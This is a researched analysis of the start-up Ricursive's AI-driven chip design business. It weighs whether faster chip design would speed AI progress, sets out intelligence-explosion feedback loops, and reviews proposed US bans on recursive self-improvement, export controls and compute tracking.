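Huxiu concludes in its survey that design data and reusable components are the main barriers to entering chip design, and it is cautious about companies like Ricursive. It expects quicker returns from firms like ChipAgents, which learn from each customer's projects while working inside that customer's tools. Ricursive gives up some of this learning by not training on customers' designs, and hopes to make up the difference with synthetic circuits. Cognichip is taking a similar approach and already has many more named customers.

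Components may be a harder problem than data. A data-centre chip needs memory interfaces and very fast links to other chips, which mix digital logic with sensitive analogue circuits and must be shown to work in manufactured silicon. Jalapeño, for example, has a separate piece of silicon for its network links. Broadcom can reuse such parts from earlier projects, and Synopsys and Cadence license them to others. Ricursive has not announced a library of its own. It can buy licences, as most chip companies do, but then part of a designless customer's money goes to Ricursive's competitors, and the AI cannot redesign the licensed parts to suit the rest of the chip.

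At least at first, Ricursive doesn't have to persuade chipmakers to trust its timing engine for sign-off, because they can check the chosen design with PrimeTime. The weakness of this arrangement is that Synopsys and Cadence control the sign-off tools. Huxiu warns that EDA companies could restrict outside agents' access to their software. That would risk annoying large customers who want to use those agents, so the EDA companies may prefer to compete on price or with better integration.

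The general AI laboratories are a more serious threat. OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip using its general models and a strong engineering team, without a specialised AI company. The chip's next two generations are in development. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft also have chip programmes, and that Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it wants an in-house design effort. Jeff Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, will also work on chip design, according to Huxiu.

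The companies that spend the most on AI computing, and are furthest above the break-even thresholds, are unlikely customers for designless chips because they already have design teams or are hiring them. Ricursive could still sell them tools. For complete designs, it would have to find customers that spend perhaps $50 million to $500 million a year on a stable workload and don't want to hire hundreds of engineers. Cheaper design would bring more companies into this group, since the thresholds fall in proportion to the cost of design.

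Ricursive may have one advantage over the laboratories. A chipmaker may hesitate to show its unreleased designs to OpenAI, which makes a competing chip, even though OpenAI doesn't plan to offer Jalapeño to others. An independent company that works with everyone's tools and has no chips of its own would be a safer partner. But Huxiu points out that chipmakers can easily come to see companies like Ricursive as competitors, which makes it harder for these companies to get data and cooperation. Goldie's public interest in building Ricursive's own chips adds to that concern. Ricursive could reduce it by keeping the two businesses apart or by promising to stay out of its customers' markets, but such a promise would limit the third phase.

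## Whether faster chip design would speed up AI

Goldie and Mirhoseini believe that faster chip design would speed up AI as a whole. The argument they made to Sequoia Capital has four steps:

1. More effective computing produces better AI.
2. The time it takes to design chips limits how much effective computing there is.
3. AI can cut that time.
4. The better AI that results can cut it further, and the cycle repeats.

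The first step has strong support, and OpenAI's nine-month Jalapeño project gives some support to the third. The second and fourth steps are weaker because much of the wait for a new chip comes after its designers have finished.

### More computing and better AI

Language models improve predictably as developers use more computing to train them, a pattern that researchers call a scaling law. In the version that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, the part of a model's prediction error that more training can remove falls roughly as

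avoidable error ∝ C^(−0.15)

where C is the number of operations in training. Doubling C cuts this error by about 10 percent, and each further cut of 10 percent takes another doubling. Small improvements in chips therefore do little for a model, and it takes large, repeated ones to matter.

To support the first step, Goldie told Sequoia Capital that neural networks had existed for decades but worked poorly until powerful chips arrived. Those chips were GPUs, which engineers had originally designed for graphics. She concludes that chips made for AI models should do better still.

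Chip design is only one source of effective computing, though:

effective computing = number of chips × work per chip × efficiency of the software

A design tool mainly affects the middle term. The first term, the number of chips, has been growing quickly without one. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says the number of AI chips produced has been roughly doubling every year. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 5.7 over 30 months, while a new chip that does twice the work of the last one contributes a factor of 2.

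### The cycle-time calculation

Suppose a generation of chips takes 24 months to design and 6 months to manufacture and test. If AI makes design s times as fast, the whole cycle takes

24 ÷ s + 6 months

If chip design became 10 times faster, the cycle would fall from 30 months to 8.4, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even instant design would leave 6 months, so the cycle can't become more than five times faster.

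Six months is an optimistic estimate for all the work that follows tape-out. Jalapeño's first samples took about that long to arrive, but most of its production is likely to come two years after tape-out. Google's Trillium taped out in October 2022 and became generally available to cloud customers 26 months later, in December 2024. Google had already used it to train its own models by then.

The table repeats the calculation with 12 months after tape-out, which allows for a six-month respin, and with 24 months, which is closer to how long these two chips took.

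| Design speed | Design time (months) | Cycle with 6 months after tape-out | With 12 months | With 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 24 | 30 | 36 | 48 |
| 2 times faster | 12 | 18 (gain 1.7×) | 24 (1.5×) | 36 (1.3×) |
| 4 times faster | 6 | 12 (2.5×) | 18 (2×) | 30 (1.6×) |
| 10 times faster | 2.4 | 8.4 (3.6×) | 14.4 (2.5×) | 26.4 (1.8×) |
| Instant | 0 | 6 (5×) | 12 (3×) | 24 (2×) |

On this evidence, designing a chip ten times faster would bring it into widespread use a little less than twice as fast. The gain would be smaller for a project as quick as Jalapeño, with its nine months of design and two years of later work. Removing the design time entirely would shorten the total from 33 months to 24, making the project about 1.4 times as fast.

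The calculation also assumes that a company finishes one chip before it starts the next, but large chipmakers overlap their projects. The tape-outs of Google's TPU v5e, TPU v5p and Trillium were each 13 months apart, though a chip of this kind usually takes longer than that to design. A company with three teams, each on a 30-month project, can already release a chip every 10 months. Faster design would let the same teams release more chips, but every extra chip needs its own masks, factory time and software. The company may therefore prefer to release chips at the same rate and start each one later, with a more up-to-date specification.

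The fourth step of the founders' argument, in which better AI keeps shortening design, is also limited by the time needed after tape-out. If that time is 6 months, the favourable case, and each generation of chips leads to AI that designs the next one twice as fast, the cycles last 30, 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months. Five generations then take 76.5 months instead of 150, a large saving, but the fifth cycle is already close to the 6-month minimum, so later chips arrive at an almost steady rate. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation would have to bring a bigger improvement than the last, or AI would have to speed up manufacturing as well.

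### What design speed does not change

Designing chips faster would not make new manufacturing processes available sooner. TSMC began volume production of 3 nm chips at the end of 2022 and of 2 nm chips in late 2025. By TSMC's figures, chips made on the newer process use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. A company with an 8.4-month design cycle would design about four chips on one process before the next became available, and the later chips could improve on the first only through better architecture and layout.

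How much shorter cycles help depends on the size of that improvement. Suppose each generation now does twice as much work per watt every 30 months, with a factor of 1.4 coming from the manufacturing process and 1.43 from the design. Efficiency then grows by a factor of 1.32 a year. If the design cycle fell to 8.4 months while the process improved only as fast as before, efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.9 a year, provided each redesign still gained 43 percent. The factor would be 2.7 if the process gains also came every 8.4 months. If each quick redesign gained only 10 percent, and the process improved at its current rate, efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.31 a year, no faster than it does now. OpenAI's models reduced the area of Jalapeño's main arithmetic units by 8 to 10 percent, but that figure reflects layout and circuit improvements and leaves out what a new architecture could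 add.

Factories and packaging plants limit how many chips can be made, whoever designs them. AI chips need advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory on a shared base, and TSMC told investors in 2025 that it was trying to double its packaging capacity within the year. Memory was scarce too. The Korean company SK Hynix, a leading maker of the stacked memory used with AI processors, said in October 2025 that customers had already bought its entire 2026 output. A start-up with a brilliant design for a data-centre chip would still have had to wait for packaging and memory.

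The finished chips also need electricity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that his company's main problem was now a lack of powered buildings to plug chips into, rather than a shortage of chips. This helps Ricursive's case in one way, because on a site with a fixed supply of 100 megawatts, a chip that does 25 percent more work per watt provides 25 percent more computing without a new grid connection. But the site gains this only as its owner replaces the old chips, so replacing a quarter of them each year would add about 6 percent in the first year.

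Writing software for a new chip also takes time, and AI is already shortening this step. After Jalapeño's first samples came back, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to rewrite the programs that run a model's attention and expert layers on the chip. Huxiu reports that the new versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those human experts had written.

Chip design still matters despite these limits. When factory space, memory and power are scarce, getting more work out of each wafer and each watt is one of the few ways left to increase computing. But this is more a reason to design better chips than to design chips faster, and the founders' second step is about how long design takes.

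### Chips that arrive sooner and chips that fit better

A company that brings one chip to market a year earlier has better computing for a year, until everyone else catches up. A better fit between its chip and its AI model would give the company an advantage for as long as the fit lasted.

Mirhoseini argues for a better fit because AI methods change faster than anyone can build chips. As a result, she told Sequoia Capital, developers "can't have much of co-design between chips and models". Huxiu reports that chip companies therefore have to forecast workloads years ahead, and that by the time a chip is finished, AI has sometimes moved to a kind of calculation the chip doesn't support.

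The founders helped estimate the possible gain while at Google. In *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (2022), Dan Zhang, Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues searched jointly for a chip's architecture and the best way to run a given model on it. On average, chips optimised for a single model did 3.7 times as much work per watt of rated power as Google's TPU v3, while a chip optimised for the whole set of models did 2.4 times as much. Specialising for one model instead of several therefore increased work per watt by a factor of about 1.5.

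These results come from simulations with models such as BERT and EfficientNet, which are tiny by today's standards. The simulations also left the models unchanged, whereas Mirhoseini wants to change the model and the chip together. Still, the factor of 1.5 is a useful guide. OpenAI gained about as much on Jalapeño by rewriting software for the existing chip, so companies can get much of the benefit of a good fit between software and chip without waiting for a new chip.

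A shorter cycle preserves more of the gain from fitting a chip to a model. Suppose a chip made for today's models does 1.5 times as much work as a general one, and half of the extra disappears with each year that the specification ages. The chip would do 1.09 times as much work as a general one after 30 months, and 1.31 times as much after 8.4 months. Cutting the cycle from 30 months to 8.4 would therefore make the chip about 20 percent more useful on arrival. The one-year half-life is a guess. Models have used the Transformer design since 2017, which suggests slower ageing, but changes such as mixtures of experts have altered how much memory and communication they need.

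A 20 percent improvement would be worth a great deal to a company that spends billions on computing, but it would contribute only modestly to AI progress. By the scaling law above, it would cut a model's avoidable error by less than 3 percent.

### Forethought's three feedback loops

Chip design is part of a larger set of feedback loops. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, distinguishes three of them. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that progress keeps accelerating.

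| Feedback loop | What AI improves | What each round has to wait for | Ricursive's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Experiments and training runs | Ripple-65B |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing processes | Design, manufacture and installation | Chip design, but not manufacturing processes |
| Chip production | The number of factories and the machines in them | Construction of factories and equipment | None |

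Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that any of the three feedback loops could drive accelerating progress by itself. They expect the two hardware loops to start more gradually than the software loop but think they could eventually become very fast too. They estimate that effective computing could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before it reached physical limits. At one doubling a year, 20 orders of magnitude would take 66 years, so factories and power supplies matter far more than these limits over the next few years.

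A companion analysis, by Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asks when the software loop would accelerate. The answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does the research, a doubling of software efficiency also doubles the amount of research that the same chips can do. In the simplest version of the model, the time each doubling takes then changes by a factor of

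2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 1, the pace stays constant, and if r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows. Eth and Davidson think r may well be above 1, but the estimates come from a few areas of AI and vary widely.

The formula leaves out fixed delays, such as the time a factory takes to make a chip, and this delay is the main difference between chips and software. A chip loop with the same r would accelerate at first and then slow to the pace of the factory, unless AI sped up the factory too. Software has a milder version of this problem because training new systems takes time, which Eth and Davidson treat as a possible bottleneck. They also consider whether researchers need fast-growing computing power to discover better algorithms. If researchers do, the software loop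 depends on the hardware loops, and better chips would matter even if most progress came from software.

### Whether software or hardware will set the pace

The case for hardware is that more chips can run more AI workers. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the world's chips could run 270 million AI workers in one year, doubling chip production would allow about 540 million the next. A chip that costs $2 an hour to run but does the work of a skilled person could earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Returns like that would attract trillions of dollars to chip production. This argument is mainly about building factories, though, and a company that shortens chip design contributes to production only indirectly.

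Those who expect software to dominate have the better recent evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's work on AI research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. This doubling happened within about a year and needed no new chip design process. It is as large as the gain that instant chip design would bring with a two-year wait after tape-out.

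GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* gives a reason why this could continue. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and copies of AI systems could add the equivalent of millions more. GovAI, an AI policy institute, thinks that years of progress could then happen in months or less. The number of chips limits how many copies can run, but companies can move existing chips from serving customers to research much sooner than they can design new ones.

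Others doubt that either loop will be so unconstrained. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that progress could slow down as well as speed up. At a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), experts disagreed about how far the automation of AI research could go. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) traces the disagreement to their different assumptions and identifies evidence that could help resolve it.

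Over the next two or three years, better software will probably speed up AI more than faster chip design, because software improvements can reach users in weeks, while chips whose design starts now will mostly run in 2028 or later. Chip design could matter more after that, particularly if AI research needs much more computing for experiments. OpenAI and Synopsys are working on tools similar to Ricursive's, so if Ricursive failed, the industry might be delayed by only a few months.

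### Whether proposed US bans would reach chip design

Governments have begun to consider limits on AI that improves AI, and the differences in how they define it matter for chips. AISI uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the full automation of AI research and development. Ricursive's cycle wouldn't meet that definition for a long time, because people choose the workload, approve the design and run the factory. American bills are less precise about what they cover.

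The broadest bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Sanders and Casar explain in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the bill would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

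*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill's text. The part of the bill most relevant to Ricursive is a list of six "precursor" traits. The first is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits. It uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

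A narrow reading would exclude chip design, since laying out a memory block is hardware engineering and the same software could lay out a chip for a hearing aid. A broad reading would cover anything that greatly accelerates AI development, including a tool that delivers better AI chips sooner. The founders' statements would support the broad reading. Mirhoseini told Sequoia Capital that with faster chip design "we get to the next generation of AI faster". If the arithmetic above is right, a defence lawyer could respond that the tool does accelerate AI development, but not greatly.

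Ripple-65B might cause the company more trouble under the bill than its layout tools would. Ripple is a coding agent, and much of AI research is writing and running code. If a regulator decided that Ripple could automate part of that research, the ban on possession would apply to Ricursive and everyone who had downloaded the model. According to Reason, the bill's sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so the bill may cover many existing systems.

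The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, and he thinks it might win Republican votes. When asked how such a ban would work, he referred back to the broader bill, so the narrow version would still need a definition of what it would ban.

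Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would have a federal agency regulate the advanced chips that AI laboratories use, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, who had seen only press reports of the bill. Stan writes that it would also ban models that recursively self-improve, or that change their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until the agency approves them. A placement network that improves with each block it trains on doesn't obviously "self-improve" in this sense, because people decide when to train it and on what, but the chips it helped to design could still fall under the agency's rules.

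A more modest proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would start by measuring the problem. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced the bill, which would direct a federal centre to track "how AI systems autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models". It would also let federal evaluators ask developers to estimate how much work AI completes without human review, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The office's summary doesn't mention chips, so these measurements could miss any speed-up that comes from AI improving hardware.

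Anthropic's internal safety policy has a similar gap. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy counts acceleration as dramatic only if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if the cause is plausibly AI automating research "rather than acceleration in compute or other inputs". An AI-designed chip that doubled a laboratory's computing power might count as growth in compute, even though AI caused it. Separating research automation from growth in compute is sensible for measuring automation, but a regulator interested in the total speed of AI progress would need to count both.

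A bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would prohibit new AI data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). A ban on new data centres alone would make efficient chips more valuable, because replacing old chips would become the main way to add computing power. But the bill would also stop companies from upgrading existing data centres, which could prevent them from replacing those chips.

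### Export controls and the tracking of computing power

Cheaper custom chips would complicate export controls, which rate chips by their technical specifications. The rule that the US Commerce Department adopted in October 2023 uses a measure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 16,000. The rule's main threshold is 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips that have high performance for their area. The rule applies to custom chips as well as to Nvidia's.

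The score measures how fast a chip could calculate if its arithmetic units were always busy, and a custom chip can keep them busier. Suppose a chip with a score of 4,700 is made for one model and spends less time waiting for data, so that it does twice as much useful work per unit of score. It would match a general chip with a score of 9,400 but stay under the main threshold. As AI gets better at fitting chips to models, a given score becomes a worse measure of what a chip can do.

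Legislation might not solve this. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2026), or AI OVERWATCH Act, would write into law the bans on exporting advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, according to Traders Union's *U.S. senators introduce AI chip export curbs for China and other adversaries*. If custom designs made the law's definitions outdated, they would be harder to revise than definitions in a regulation.

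The US can also restrict exports of chip design tools. In May 2025, the Commerce Department told the large EDA companies to stop selling to China, and it lifted the restriction about six weeks later. The department could restrict Ricursive's platform in the same way, as long as the company keeps the software on its own computers or those of approved customers. It can't restrict Ripple-65B this way, because anyone can already download it. The general version is not a chip design system, but a foreign company could train it further on its own tools and designs.

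The world's computing power would also become harder to track. Analysts now estimate much of it from the sales of a few companies, above all Nvidia, whose chips have published specifications. If hundreds of companies ordered their own chips and never sold them, outsiders would not know how many there were or how fast they ran. Laws that rely on measuring training computation would be harder to enforce too. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who knows how many hours a cluster ran still needs the chips' real speed to work out the total.

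But custom chips would still depend on a few manufacturers. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced logic chips outside China, and most of the stacked memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Regulators could count wafers and memory at these companies' factories instead of tracking sales. US rules have already moved in this direction. Since January 2025, they have required factories to presume that an advanced chip falls under the AI chip controls unless an approved designer or packaging company shows otherwise.

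In a designless industry, a company like Ricursive would presumably have to become one of those approved designers. It would know the intended workload of every chip it designed, which a factory doesn't know, and could report suspicious orders. That would give regulators a useful new source of information if a few trusted companies did most of the designing. If the tools spread until any small team could design an advanced chip, regulators would have to rely on the factories.
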